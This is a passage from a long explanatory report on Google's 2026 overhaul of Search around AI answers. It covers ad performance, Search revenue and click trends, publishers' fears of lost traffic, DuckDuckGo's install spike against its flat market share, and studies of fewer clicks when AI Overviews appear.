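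PPC Land also lists several smaller tests. In one that ran for four months, Xavier Mantica paid $100.37 per conversion with AI Max and $43.97 with phrase match. Lunio, which detects invalid ad traffic such as bot clicks, reported 72% more of it with AI Max in retail search than in its comparison group. Like Smarter Ecommerce, Lunio has a commercial interest in the problem it measured.

Google's own figures are all positive, but they use different comparisons:

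| When Google gave the figure | Claimed gain in conversions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 14% | Advertisers who turn on AI Max, at a similar cost |
| April 2026 | 7% on average | All AI Max features against its search matching alone, without retailers |
| May 2026 | 27% | AI Max against campaigns that mostly use exact and phrase match |

The fall from 14% to 7% doesn't necessarily mean AI Max got worse, since the April comparison group already used part of it. Google left retailers out of the 7% figure and Smarter Ecommerce studied only retailers, so AI Max could help a law firm or a software company and still be a poor deal for a shoe shop. Google gave no data that outsiders could use to check its figures.

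An advertiser's safest approach is probably to split a campaign at random and compare profit, not just the number of conversions. That would test AI Max as a whole, but it wouldn't show whether ads in AI answers work, because Google doesn't report them separately.

### How advertisers have reacted

Some specialists think advertisers have little choice but to try the new placements. Seer Interactive's *From PMax to AI Max* called testing them a priority, especially for companies that had become less visible since AI answers arrived, though the agency also thought many advertisers were right to hesitate. Lower click rates explain some of the pressure. PPC Land reported Adthena data showing that the share of people who clicked on search ads was 8 to 12 percentage points lower when an AI Overview appeared, but searches that trigger overviews may attract fewer ad clicks anyway.

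WordStream, which publishes advice for search advertisers, was more positive about the formats. It wrote that Conversational Discovery ads answer the user's query "rather than interrupt it".

The complaints are mostly about control over which searches trigger ads. Michael Hulsmann of SearchSavior pointed out that Google keeps loosening the rules for matching ads to searches but not the strict rules for blocking them, so an advertiser can block an unwanted search and still pay for a very similar one worded differently. Mike Ryan of Smarter Ecommerce found that about 71% of exact match appearances were truly exact by July 2026, down from nearly 100% in early 2025. His data covered 383 million ad appearances for online shops in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

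Advertisers also disagreed about the September experiment. Anthony Higman, who runs ADSQUIRE and first spotted it, called it "a big deal" because advertisers had previously needed automation to appear in AI answers. Schwartz accepted Google's description of it as a small experiment. The later release suggests Higman was right about its importance. The release helps advertisers who want to appear in AI answers while keeping control of their keywords, but it removes one way to avoid appearing there.

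Unlike Google, Microsoft has guaranteed since December 2025 that exact match keywords on its search engine take priority over every other type of campaign competing for the same space.

### Can readers tell an ad from an answer?

Google promises a clear "Sponsored" label on ads in its AI answers. In Schwartz's test, one label covered each row of four products, under the heading "You might consider these related products". The ads came after the answer, which also helped to set them apart. Highlighted Answers appear in the same list as the unpaid recommendations, so their position doesn't distinguish them. A reader who misses the label could easily mistake the ad for one of those recommendations.

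The wording of ads can also make them harder to distinguish from answers. Most people allow for a company praising its own product in a conventional ad, but an explainer from Gemini may sound much like the answer around it. In November, Google tested AI-written summaries above groups of ads, which described what all the advertisers were offering (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Ads AI-Generated Summaries Above & Within Search Ads*). Someone used to AI Overviews might assume that such a summary covered the whole web.

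Google says people click on sponsored and unpaid products in AI Mode's product lists at similar rates. Schwartz doubted that the same would be true of text links. Even for products, similar rates could mean that people find the ads as useful as the other results, or that they don't notice which ones are ads. To find out, researchers would have to ask people afterwards which items were ads.

Google also cites a survey it commissioned from Ipsos, in which 75% of respondents reported faster, more confident decisions with AI Mode. The 13,189 respondents were online shoppers who already used Google's AI features for shopping, so people who distrust those features were probably underrepresented. Confidence is also a poor measure of whether the label works, because a shopper who mistakes an ad for impartial advice may feel confident.

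## Why did Google rebuild Search around AI answers, and has it paid?

Google says people like its AI answers and search more when they get them. Outside analysts put more weight on the threat from ChatGPT and other assistants. The financial results so far are mixed. Search revenue kept growing through 2026, but the growth rate fell from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, and Google named AI Mode's low advertising income as one of the reasons.

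### Competition from AI assistants

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google began its first public test of AI answers in Search six months later. Google had already been developing language models for years, so ChatGPT probably influenced the timing more than the idea.

In Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026), Michael Smith of Carnegie Mellon University said Google now faces rivals "who actually have competitive products", unlike Bing and the little-known search engines it used to compete with. Chirag Shah of the University of Washington said Google was "cannibalizing its own product", because people who rely on AI Overviews don't click on ads. He thought Google had no choice, "because if they don't, somebody else will". On this view, Google earns less when people search in AI Mode, but it would earn nothing from those searches if they moved to ChatGPT.

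Usage figures show that the assistants have many users, but not how many searches Google has lost to them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Google's own assistant, the Gemini app, grew from 950 million monthly users in July 2026 to a billion users by October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The two are hard to compare because the ChatGPT figure is more than a year old and counts weekly rather than monthly users. Many people also use both.

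The number of Google searches is still rising, but assistants could be taking a growing share of people's questions. Suppose someone asked Google 10 questions a week in 2022, and now asks Google 12 and ChatGPT 8. Google's count has risen by 20%, while its share of that person's questions has fallen from 100% to 60%. Google reports changes in its search count, but it can't fully measure changes in its share.

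### Do AI answers make people search more?

Google has made this claim in every quarter of 2026. In the *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, said searches were at an all-time high and that AI Overviews were driving the growth (Pichai, 2026). In July, he said AI Mode was also adding to the total. In October, he reported the fastest year-on-year growth in searches in five years.

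Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors that "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental", according to Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026). An incremental query is one the person would not otherwise have made on Google.

Google could test this by giving AI Mode to one random group of users, withholding it from another and comparing how much each group searched. It may well have done so, but it has not published the results. The reported removal of the AI Mode button from the search bar could be such a test, but *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026) says Google has not explained it.

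Other things also pushed the numbers up. Pichai said Search usage reached a record during the men's football World Cup in June and July. Google also spent the year making AI Mode easier to open, and conversations produce more queries. Someone who asks about growing tomatoes on a balcony and then adds "what about lettuce?" and "how often do I water them?" may count as having made three queries. Google has not said how it counts follow-ups, which people may ask because they are interested or because the first answer didn't address their question.

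So the claim is plausible, and Google has the data to check it. Outsiders know only the direction of the trend, because Google has not published the growth rate or said how much of the growth comes from AI Mode.

### Cheaper models

Google could offer AI answers to more than two billion people only if each one was cheap enough, and a rough comparison shows the margin might be thin. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or at least 1.25 trillion a quarter. Its third-quarter Search revenue of $63.35 billion works out to about 5 cents per search. An AI answer like the one priced earlier would cost 3.6 cents at the prices Google charges developers, or about 70% of the revenue from a search.

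Google's own costs are lower than its list prices, and they have been falling. Pichai said in April that the cost of "core AI responses" had dropped by more than 30% since AI Overviews and AI Mode moved to Gemini 3. In July he said the cost of AI Mode responses had reached its lowest level since launch. He didn't give the actual cost either time, and both statements predate Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

Better models made AI answers good enough to show more widely, and cheaper models made it affordable to do so. These improvements explain why Google could rebuild Search in 2026 when it couldn't in 2023, but they don't explain its motive.

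### Investors and the antitrust case

Google has not named pressure from investors as a reason for rebuilding Search. Investors had worried that Google was falling behind in AI, and in May 2026 Marketplace ran a story headlined "Google was supposed to lose the AI race. Instead, it's thriving." But by the summer they were not treating its parent company, Alphabet, as a company in trouble. In July, Bank of America analyst Justin Post valued Alphabet at about 22 times the earnings he expected for 2027, and called that normal for the company.

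The US antitrust rulings fit the timing even less well, and the case can't have been the original reason for AI Overviews or AI Mode. AI Overviews launched in the US three months before a federal court ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. AI Mode reached all US adults before the remedies ruling of September 2025.

The remedies ruling could have strengthened Google's commitment to AI answers. It limited the exclusive deals that helped make Google the default search engine on phones and browsers, which gave Google more reason to win users with the product itself. This is an inference, and Google's executives don't appear to have made the connection in public. AdExchanger's *Google shakes off its troubles and outperforms on revenue yet again* noted that the antitrust suits did not come up on one earnings call.

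Competition therefore seems to best explain why Google began rebuilding Search, and cheaper models why it could change so much of it. The growth in searches gave Google a reason to continue, provided the extra searches eventually make money.

### Search revenue quarter by quarter

Alphabet reports Search revenue under the heading "Google Search & other", which also includes ads in Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play app store.

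| Quarter | Growth on a year earlier | Changes to AI answers in the same quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 14.5%, per Slashdot | AI Mode reached Britain and many other countries |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 17% | AI Mode added more than 40 countries and territories, and Gemini 3 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 19% | Personal Intelligence came to AI Mode in the US |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 17% | Google launched the new Search box and linked AI Overviews to AI Mode |
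| Third quarter of 2026 | 12% | Information agents and generative UI reached more people |

The 17% for late 2025 comes from Pichai in *Q4 earnings call*, where he said that Search "continued to accelerate". The figures available in April showed growth speeding up as AI Mode spread around the world, but by October the same table could suggest that growth was slowing. Neither pattern shows that AI Mode caused the change, because the economy, exchange rates and advertisers' budgets were changing too.

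Search revenue rose 12% to $63.35 billion in the third quarter, which implies an increase of roughly $6.8 billion from a year earlier. Analysts had expected growth of 15%, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Alphabet just had its worst day as a public company*. Duane Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, put the shortfall at about $1.6 billion. Search had also missed forecasts the quarter before. Revenue was essentially flat compared with the second quarter, according to Newsroom America's *Google and Reddit Both Stumble as AI Search Eats the Web's Traffic* (2026).

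These figures leave out any subscription revenue the new features may have brought in, because Google counts subscription fees separately from Search revenue. Google offered several of the features first to people who pay for AI Pro or Ultra. Pichai said the first quarter was the strongest yet for Google's consumer AI plans, mainly because of the Gemini app. Google has not said how many people subscribed to get the Search features.

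### The slowdown was in clicks

Alphabet's quarterly filing splits the growth into two parts. Paid clicks rose 8% in the third quarter, as Rijo reported, and the average price of a click rose 4%. Together they give:

1.08 × 1.04 = 1.123

That is growth of 12.3%, close to the reported 12%. Rounding could account for the difference.

Over the first nine months of 2026, clicks grew by 11% and prices by 4%. If clicks were spread about evenly across the quarters of 2025, they grew by about 12.5% in the first half of 2026 and 8% in the third quarter, because (12.5 + 12.5 + 8) ÷ 3 = 11. Growth in clicks therefore slowed by four or five percentage points, while growth in prices hardly changed.

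Advertisers were still willing to pay more for each click, so there is little sign here that they had lost confidence in Google's ads. People clicked on ads less often than the growth in searches might suggest, as one would expect if many of the new searches took place in AI Mode, where some answers carry no ads and others address questions unlikely to lead directly to a purchase.

The split is not conclusive. Retailers who cut their budgets would also reduce clicks, because their ads would appear less often. Without the growth rate for searches, nobody outside Google can work out how many paid clicks each search produces.

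### How more searches can bring in less money per search

Monetisation here means the advertising revenue Google earns per search. It can fall even if no type of search earns less than before. Take some invented numbers, in which an ordinary search earns 5 cents on average and an AI Mode query earns 2 cents:

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary searches | 1,000 | 1,050 | +5% |
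| AI Mode queries | 100 | 300 | +200% |
| All queries | 1,100 | 1,350 | +23% |
| Revenue | $52.00 | $58.50 | +12.5% |
| Revenue per query | 4.7 cents | 4.3 cents | −8% |

Searches grow much faster than revenue because most of the new ones are the lower-earning kind. In this example, Google still earns $6.50 more than the year before.

Whether AI Mode deserves the credit depends on how many of its extra queries were "incremental", to use Schindler's word, and how many replaced ordinary searches. Suppose that 120 of the 200 extra AI Mode queries were new and 80 replaced ordinary searches. The 200 queries earned $4, but the 80 ordinary searches would have earned the same amount, so AI Mode would have added nothing to revenue even though 60% of its extra queries were incremental. If only 40 had replaced ordinary searches, those searches would have earned $2, and Google would have gained $2.

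AI Mode raises revenue if its earnings per query, as a percentage of what an ordinary search earns, exceed the percentage of its queries that replace ordinary searches. In this example both are 40%, so revenue is unchanged. Google says most AI Mode queries are incremental, meaning that fewer than half replace ordinary searches, but it has published nothing on how much AI Mode earns per query compared with an ordinary search. Its statement could therefore be true whether AI Mode is raising or lowering Search revenue.

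Averages also hide how much ad revenue varies between searches. AdExchanger pointed out that many ordinary searches show no ads because Google sees no commercial value in them. Google loses almost no ad revenue when an AI Mode query replaces a search for a film's release date, but it could lose several dollars when one replaces a search for "car insurance quote".

### What Google and analysts blamed for the slowdown

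On the October earnings call, Schindler gave four reasons why Search growth had slowed since the second quarter, according to Forrester. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, added a fifth, that Google was now comparing its results with a period when Search growth had already begun to speed up.

| Reason | Estimated effect on the five-point slowdown | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|
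| Exchange rates, which Schindler called the largest single driver | One to two points, per Forrester; Bank of America's figures imply about two | About a year, unless the dollar keeps rising |
| A stronger quarter to compare with | Up to two points, per Bank of America | Until about the middle of 2027 |
| The end of World Cup advertising | None published | Over |
| Cuts by some retail advertisers in Asia-Pacific | None published | About a year in the growth rate, though the spending may not return |
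| Lower earnings from AI Mode | None published | Until AI Mode earns more per query |

The retailers cut back after the European Union ended an exemption for low-value imports that had made it cheaper to send small parcels to customers there. The World Cup explanation is slightly weaker than it sounds, because the tournament ran from 11 June to 19 July and so was split almost equally between the second and third quarters. However, brands may have spent most of their money before and during the opening matches.

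Forrester checked the currency explanation against Alphabet's accounts. Exchange rates had added about a percentage point to company-wide growth in the second quarter and slightly reduced it in the third. Google doesn't publish these figures for Search alone, so he had to assume that exchange rates affected Search about as much as the rest of the company. He also noted that the "single largest driver" can explain less than half of the total.

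The figures for clicks and prices also cast doubt on exchange rates as the main cause. A stronger dollar reduces the dollar value of a click that a German shop pays for in euros, but it doesn't change how many people click. Price growth should therefore have slowed more than click growth, but click growth slowed more. However, rounding could hide a drop of about a point and a half in price growth, and rising prices in other currencies may have offset some of the effect.

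Bank of America's analysts estimated that Search growth slowed by three percentage points, excluding exchange-rate effects, Lichtenberg reported. They attributed most of the slowdown to a comparison that was two points harder than in the previous quarter. That leaves about one point for the World Cup, the Asian retailers and AI answers combined. One point is roughly $570 million a quarter, which is small for a business of this size.

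That remainder probably understates the effect of AI answers. Searches were growing faster than in the previous quarter, which should have raised revenue growth. If it did, something else must have lowered growth by more than one point. The analysts described AI Overviews as a small drag in the quarter, "likely bigger" outside the US, where Google had only begun adding ads to them.

Schindler cited the "lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode". Slashdot's story, which quotes The Register at length, presents this as the cause of the slowdown and doesn't mention the other three causes he listed. That makes AI Mode sound more important than Schindler did. It is still the most informative item on his list, because he was admitting something about Google's own product that gave investors a reason to sell.

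### Data centres and the fall in Alphabet's shares

Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier. About two-thirds went on servers and networking equipment and the rest on data centres. It plans to spend up to $205 billion in all of 2026, and more in 2027.

Alphabet's capital spending also supports businesses other than Search, so comparing it with the revenue from AI answers doesn't show that they lose money. Alphabet doesn't publish Search's share of the spending. Lichtenberg describes Google Cloud, which rents computing power and AI models to other companies, as the business where the spending goes. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.71 billion in the quarter. Bank of America expects Alphabet to sell $75 billion of its own AI chips to outside customers in 2027. The equipment Alphabet is buying will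 also last for several years, so its cost is deducted from profit gradually.

Google's total cost can rise even as the cost per answer falls. Google said in May that queries in AI Mode had more than doubled every quarter. If the cost of an answer drops by 30% while the number of answers doubles, the total cost rises by 40% (0.7 × 2 = 1.4).

Alphabet's net income fell to about $26 billion from $35 billion a year earlier. Xinhua's figures suggest that the cause was Alphabet's shareholdings in other companies, which lost $8.66 billion after gaining $10.73 billion a year earlier. That swing of more than $19 billion is over twice the fall in net income. The Register suggested that the spending had hurt profits, but operating income, which excludes those investments, rose by 30%.

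Cash is a bigger concern. Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for equipment, was about minus $9.1 billion. Analysts had expected roughly minus $2.7 billion, according to Forrester.

Alphabet's Class A shares fell 12.6% the day after the results, their worst day since they began trading in 2004, and the company lost about $482 billion in market value. Lichtenberg says Search triggered the fall, while Newsroom America attributes it mainly to worries about data centre spending. The news about Search and spending came out together, so we can't tell from the share price how much investors thought AI Mode had cost Google.

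Post still recommended the shares, but he now valued the core search business at about ten times earnings, compared with 18.7 for the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Jeffrey Wlodarczak of Pivotal Research said pessimists would call it the first quarter in which AI was "starting to seriously hurt their search business".

### Is the gap temporary?

Forrester separates reasons that will fade by themselves, such as currencies and football tournaments, from AI Mode, which will lower the average further as more people use it, until Google finds a way to earn more from it. The distinction is useful, though he acknowledges an interest in the subject because he runs a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers.

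Part of that may be fairly easy. Until the expansion of 28 October, Google had shown ads in AI Mode only in the US, according to Slashdot's extract, so AI Mode queries elsewhere earned no ad revenue. Schindler said the company was "taking our monetization footprint global for the first time". Any ad revenue from those queries would raise the average.

The kind of question people ask is a harder problem. Schindler called many of these questions "upper funnel", a marketing term for the stage when someone is still exploring and has not decided what to buy. He presented this as an opportunity to reach customers earlier, but advertisers usually pay less for that attention because fewer of the people who click will buy anything. For example, someone who asks how to start running may buy shoes a month later from a shop whose ad they never saw.

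Tom Davenport of Babson College told Marketplace that the fall in the shares was an overreaction and that Google had "always been pretty good" at making money from new features. The shift to phones offers some support for his view. In the early 2010s, Google's average price per click fell as people moved from computers to phones, where ads earned less, but its revenue kept growing. However, a search on a phone still led to a list of links and ads. An AI answer can leave people with no reason to click, and adding more ads to it could make people trust or use it less.

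Results for the fourth quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027 will be hard to interpret, because Google will be comparing them with year-earlier quarters in which Search grew by 17% and 19%. Growth could slow again even if AI Mode starts to earn as much as ordinary search.

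## How did publishers, users and critics react?

Publishers mostly reacted with resignation, and search consultants disagreed about how much more traffic publishers would lose because of the overhaul. DuckDuckGo, a small search engine that lets people turn AI off, reported a jump in new users, but its share of searches had not risen by September. Some of the alarm in May came from false reports that Google had removed links from its results.

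### Reports that the links were gone

On 19 May, TechCrunch published an article headlined "Google Search as you know it is over", which declared the end of the "ten blue links", a common name for the classic results page. Two days later it added a note that links are "not entirely gone", according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that compared the coverage. TechCrunch explained that misinterpretations of its article were spreading online.

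Google had already replied on 20 May, when its press account wrote on X that "AI Mode is not the default experience in Search" and that people using the new box would still get a range of results, as Search Engine Journal's *Google I/O Didn’t End SEO. The Risk Is Somewhere Else* (2026) reported. A spokesperson also told an editor at The Huffington Post that people have to choose to open AI Mode, according to Notebookcheck's *Google responds to concerns that Search is over* (2026).

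The mistake still spread. Computing's *Google Search is no longer about searching* told readers that they would get interactive AI experiences instead of a ranked list of links. The host of WNYC's programme on the change said that "Google is killing the link", and The Next Web's headline *DuckDuckGo installs jumped 18% after Google killed the blue links* (2026) implied that the links were already gone. Notebookcheck made the opposite mistake when it reassured readers that they could disable the AI summary, because Google offers no such setting.

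Some coverage also presented old material as new. The Next Web's *Google’s AI search overhaul is great for Google* (2026) quoted the search consultant Lily Ray as warning that the changes would have a "devastating impact on the Internet". Ray said this in 2025 about AI Mode's original launch, and her reaction to the May 2026 announcement was milder.

### Publishers and "Google Zero"

For *Publishers brace themselves for the zero-click era amid Google's AI search overhaul*, Digiday spoke to eight search consultants and publishing executives that week and found little panic, because they had seen the change coming. Condé Nast had already asked teams to forecast what would happen if search sent it no traffic. One publisher's head of audience said, "We no longer consider Google as a primary referrer." An executive at a global news organisation thought the business of earning money from page views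 was "all but dead".

Most of the publishers spoke anonymously, and eight interviews are too few to represent the industry. A large group like Condé Nast can prepare for lost traffic more easily than a small site. Joshua Jaffe of 70 Faces Media was less gloomy. He said publishers that still get visitors from Google can attract more, but those that have lost them will find it very hard to recover.

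These remarks reflect a fear of "Google Zero", the point at which Google sends websites practically no visitors. Nilay Patel, the editor-in-chief of The Verge, coined the term in 2024, according to Inquirer's *Should we be worried about Google Zero?* (2026), which wrongly calls him the site's CEO. Columbia Journalism Review was already describing Google Zero as a worry for journalism a year before the overhaul.

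Inquirer connected the phrase to Google making AI its default form of search, and wrote that the day had come, or "at least it's been announced", though Google had not announced that. In *What Google’s expanded AI features mean for publishers* (Brooker, 2026), Google said it still sends "billions of clicks to the web every day". That rules out a literal zero, but publishers can't tell from a single total whether they are getting closer to it.

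The News/Media Alliance, a US publishers' association, made its strongest objection in May 2025, when AI Mode launched. Its president, Danielle Coffey, said in a statement that Google was taking content by force and giving nothing back, which she called "the definition of theft." The association was "cautiously optimistic" when Google later began exploring ways for publishers to keep their content out of AI answers. It does not appear to have issued a comparable statement on the May 2026 overhaul.

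Some publishers hope Google will eventually pay them out of self-interest, because its answers depend on their work. One executive told Digiday that technology companies "can't mine their essential resources into extinction".

### What search consultants expected

Ray, who had since founded the consultancy Algorythmic, wrote on LinkedIn that it was "a big deal" that AI Mode had not become the default, Brooker reported in Press Gazette. She said many businesses could feel slightly relieved, although the new features would still take traffic from websites. She expected Google to make AI Mode the default once it earned as much from ads there as in ordinary search. If she is right, the low ad income Google reported for AI Mode in October makes an early switch less likely.

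Barry Adams, who advises news publishers, told Digiday that AI Overviews were already "extremely damaging" to websites' traffic and that the new features would make the damage worse. A few days later he told Press Gazette that he did not expect a major additional effect on publishers. Both assessments can be true if AI Overviews had done most of the harm before May. Adams thought breaking news was relatively safe, because reporters have to cover an event before AI can summarise it, and he doubted that many people would plan ahead enough to use the more advanced features.

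Others were more worried about features that make a visit unnecessary. Glenn Gabe thought information agents could sharply reduce publishers' ad revenue, because people who get updates from Google have less reason to open the source sites. Jibon Kumar Jith of Rooy SEO called the follow-up field "the real trap". In his view, the ordinary results page gets the first click, and a follow-up question then takes users into a conversation they have little reason to leave.

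Michael King, who runs the agency iPullRank, called the announcement "a pretty dark moment for the health of the open web". He advised publishers to build mailing lists and prepare for AI agents to read their sites without a person visiting.

Search Engine Journal argued that the main risk is that fewer people may need the links, even though Search still shows them. It said that people who declared search dead and people who insisted nothing had changed were both missing this risk. Its argument fits the evidence better than the headlines about vanished links did.

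### Critics, and people who saw benefits

Jay Peters of The Verge warned that the websites Google relies on could collapse if Google did everything from one search box (quoted in Schneid, 2026, *Google Shifts to AI Search*). Notebookcheck took the argument further, saying that sites without visitors can't pay for new reviews and reporting, which leaves AI models with nothing new to learn from.

Two critics in the NPR report (GBH, 2026) were more concerned about users. The technology analyst Carolina Milanesi gave the example of someone who asks an agent to find a pair of Jordans and can't be sure whether it compared shops carefully or picked one that had paid to appear. Sarah T. Roberts of UCLA said AI would make an already obscure system even harder to examine.

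In *Google's AI Shift Is Causing a Collective Freak-Out*, Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) wrote that advertisers were also alarmed by ads that sit inside AI answers and may include a chat agent, so that the customer never reaches the advertiser's website.

Unqualified praise was harder to find. A publisher's head of SEO told Digiday that the agents were "a huge leap forward" for consumers, but a big change for publishers to adapt to. Milanesi expected shopping to become easier, and Ray thought shops and local businesses might sell to more of their visitors because Google would match people to them more accurately. The blog post *The only constant is change* (2026) told readers who feared that results would be all AI to relax, but it did not celebrate the new Search.

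### Google's replies since May

Reid's main defence was that people want "a mix of both" AI and the web. She told NPR that Google had learned this from AI Overviews, and that people were now asking the questions they really had.

Asked on a podcast after the event whether Google would keep showing links, Sundar Pichai replied, "Sources and links will always be there as part of it." The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai now calls links a "part" of search* objected that links used to be the foundation of Search. That objection relies heavily on one spoken word, but Pichai's promise is also weak, because a page with a long AI answer and three small links would satisfy it.

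In late May, Pichai conceded that AI Overviews were "more opinionated than they should be", according to Anicca (2026). Google also extended Preferred Sources, which lets people choose outlets to see more often, across its AI search features.

### Did users leave for DuckDuckGo?

DuckDuckGo's chief executive, Gabriel Weinberg, accused Google of "force-feeding AI with no way to opt out". His company published figures to show that people were leaving:

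| Period | US installs | US iPhone installs | Visits to the no-AI search page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–25 May, against the previous week | Up 18.1% on average, with a peak of 30.5% | Up 33% on average, with a peak of 69.9% | Up 22.7% on average, with a peak of 27.7% |
| Late May to 1 June, against the period before the announcement | Up 61%, with a peak of 76% | Up 95% | More than triple on 28 May |

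The first row comes from CyberInsider (2026). The later install figures come from Christoffel's *DuckDuckGo keeps surging on iPhone after Google’s AI search overhaul*, and the last figure comes from the Thai news site Sanook (2026). DuckDuckGo also had its busiest search day ever on 1 June.

Figures from the app data company Apptopia give some outside support for the rise. Average daily US downloads had increased by 29%, compared with 12% worldwide, Briefs (2026) reported. The larger American increase fits DuckDuckGo's view that people were reacting to Google's announcement. But The Next Web mentions another possible cause, the news earlier in May that Chrome was installing a large AI model on people's devices without asking. Growth also sped up after news sites covered the first figures, so the publicity probably brought in some users.

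DuckDuckGo told iPhone in Canada that much of its growth came from word of mouth, especially on Reddit, where some threads had 20,000 or 40,000 upvotes (*DuckDuckGo Traffic Spikes After Google AI Overhauls Search*, 2026). *Google Search is sending users to DuckDuckGo to avoid AI search results* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that in June, Google's own AI Overviews suggested DuckDuckGo's AI-free page when people searched for phrases such as "no AI".

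A percentage rise in installs still says little about market share, because it measures new users and leaves out the people who were already searching. DuckDuckGo's *Press Center* gives its size as 9 million downloads and 3 billion searches a month. Suppose the 61% rise applied to all those downloads for a week, and each extra user made three searches a day:

- Normal downloads: 9 million ÷ 30 = 300,000 a day
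- Extra downloads: 300,000 × 0.61 × 7 = 1.28 million
- Extra searches: 1.28 million × 3 × 30 = 115 million a month
- Increase in DuckDuckGo's searches: 115 million ÷ 3 billion = 3.8%

DuckDuckGo had 1.74% of US searches in April, according to EMARKETER's *DuckDuckGo rides anti-AI backlash as Google Search shifts toward genAI*. An increase of 3.8% would raise that to about 1.81% if nobody deleted the app. If installs had stayed 61% higher until the end of September and all the new users had kept searching there, the share would have reached about 2.9%. A lasting shift of users to DuckDuckGo should therefore be visible in the autumn figures.

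### Search share after May

It isn't. These shares come from StatCounter, which counts visits that search engines send to websites:

| Search engine | Before the overhaul | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| DuckDuckGo, US | 1.84% in February, 1.74% in April | 1.73%, the average for January to September |
| DuckDuckGo, worldwide | 0.75% in March | 0.74% in September |
| Google, worldwide | 89.85% in March | 89.94% in September |
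| Bing, worldwide | 5.13% in March | 5.29% in September |

The February figure is from WebFX (2026), the March figures from WP SEO AI's *What are the 5 top search engines?* (2026), and the latest from MPG ONE's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026).

DuckDuckGo's average US share covers months before and after the overhaul. If its share was about 1.75% from January to May, it must have averaged about 1.7% from June to September. That average could include a short rise in June, but not a large and lasting one. DuckDuckGo had averaged 2.32% in 2025, so its share was falling well before Google's announcement.

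If anything, StatCounter's method should have favoured DuckDuckGo. StatCounter detects searches through the website visits they lead to, so it misses a Google search when the user is satisfied with the AI answer and doesn't click a link. People who chose DuckDuckGo to avoid AI answers would presumably click more links, so StatCounter would count a larger share of their searches.

Bing's 5.29% share was its highest for any month in StatCounter's data. Microsoft has built AI deeply into Bing, so it is hard to explain Bing's growth by users wanting to avoid AI.

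StatCounter doesn't count people who moved to ChatGPT. Similarweb found that 95% of ChatGPT's users also use Google (Southern, 2026, *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*), but that doesn't show how many of their questions they now take elsewhere. According to EMARKETER's *Google is keeping more search traffic in its own ecosystem* (2026), traditional search made up 10.52% of page visits from April to June among US desktop users tracked by the data company Datos, and AI tools made up 1.83%. AI Mode made up only 0.13% of visits in the US, and its use there was flat or falling, according to Search Engine Journal. Datos doesn't cover phones, where AI Mode may be more popular.

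DuckDuckGo had another chance to gain users in November, when Google told schools that turning off some of its AI features would also turn off Google Search. Weinberg pointed schools to instructions for making DuckDuckGo their default, according to *DuckDuckGo пропонує свої послуги школам на тлі негативної реакції домінування штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). DuckDuckGo does not appear to have said how many schools switched.

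### Do people want AI answers?

The best available survey is from August 2025, nine months before the overhaul. In it, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 65% of US adults had at least sometimes come across AI summaries in search results. Of those people, one in five (about 13% of all US adults) found the summaries "extremely or very useful", and 6% (about 4% of all US adults) trusted the information in them "a lot".

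These results show limited enthusiasm, but they don't show that most people want the summaries removed. People who find them somewhat useful aren't counted in the 20%, and may still prefer to keep them. Pew also asked about search engines in general, not just Google. No survey since May appears to have asked whether people want AI answers in Google Search or would turn them off if they could.

In a field experiment that Search Engine Journal described, AI Overviews made no difference to how people rated their search experience. The result doesn't help supporters or critics of the overviews, since it suggests that the average user neither missed nor minded them.

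DuckDuckGo has seen demand both for AI features and for ways to avoid AI content. Kamyl Bazbaz, its head of communications, told CyberInsider that its two most popular recent search features were a filter that removes AI images and Search Assist, which writes AI answers above the results. Users can switch Search Assist off, so its popularity is better evidence of what users want than Google's user count for AI Overviews.

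## What happens to websites' traffic when Google answers the question itself?

When an AI Overview appears, people make about 40% fewer clicks to websites, according to the strongest experiment so far. The loss across all searches is smaller, because many searches have no overview. Some publishers have reported much larger falls, but their figures can also reflect ranking changes and people moving to chatbots.

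### What sites get from Google, and how to measure it

Websites let Google copy their pages in return for visitors. If Google uses a recipe site's pages to answer a question and the reader never visits, the site gets nothing from the exchange.

Suppose the recipe site appears in 1,000 searches and gets 50 clicks:

- Its click-through rate is 5%, the share of appearances that lead to a click.
- Its referral traffic from Google is 50 visits.
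- The zero-click share is the proportion of all Google searches that end without a click to any website. Nobody can work this out from one site's records.

Click-through rate and traffic can move in opposite directions. If the site later appears in 2,000 searches and gets 60 clicks, its click-through rate falls to 3% while its traffic rises by a fifth. This could happen if Google started citing the site in AI Overviews but few people clicked its links there.

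### Pew's browsing data

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) followed 900 US adults who let an app record their browsing in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link in the summary itself in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

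These figures don't measure how many clicks websites lose because of the summaries, since Google shows summaries much more often for some kinds of search than for others. In Pew's data, they appeared for 8% of searches with one or two words and 53% of those with ten or more. Someone who types "facebook" almost certainly wants to visit a website, while someone who asks how tall Everest is may not need to, even without AI. Thubron went too far in TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%* by writing that the study "proves" Google wrong.

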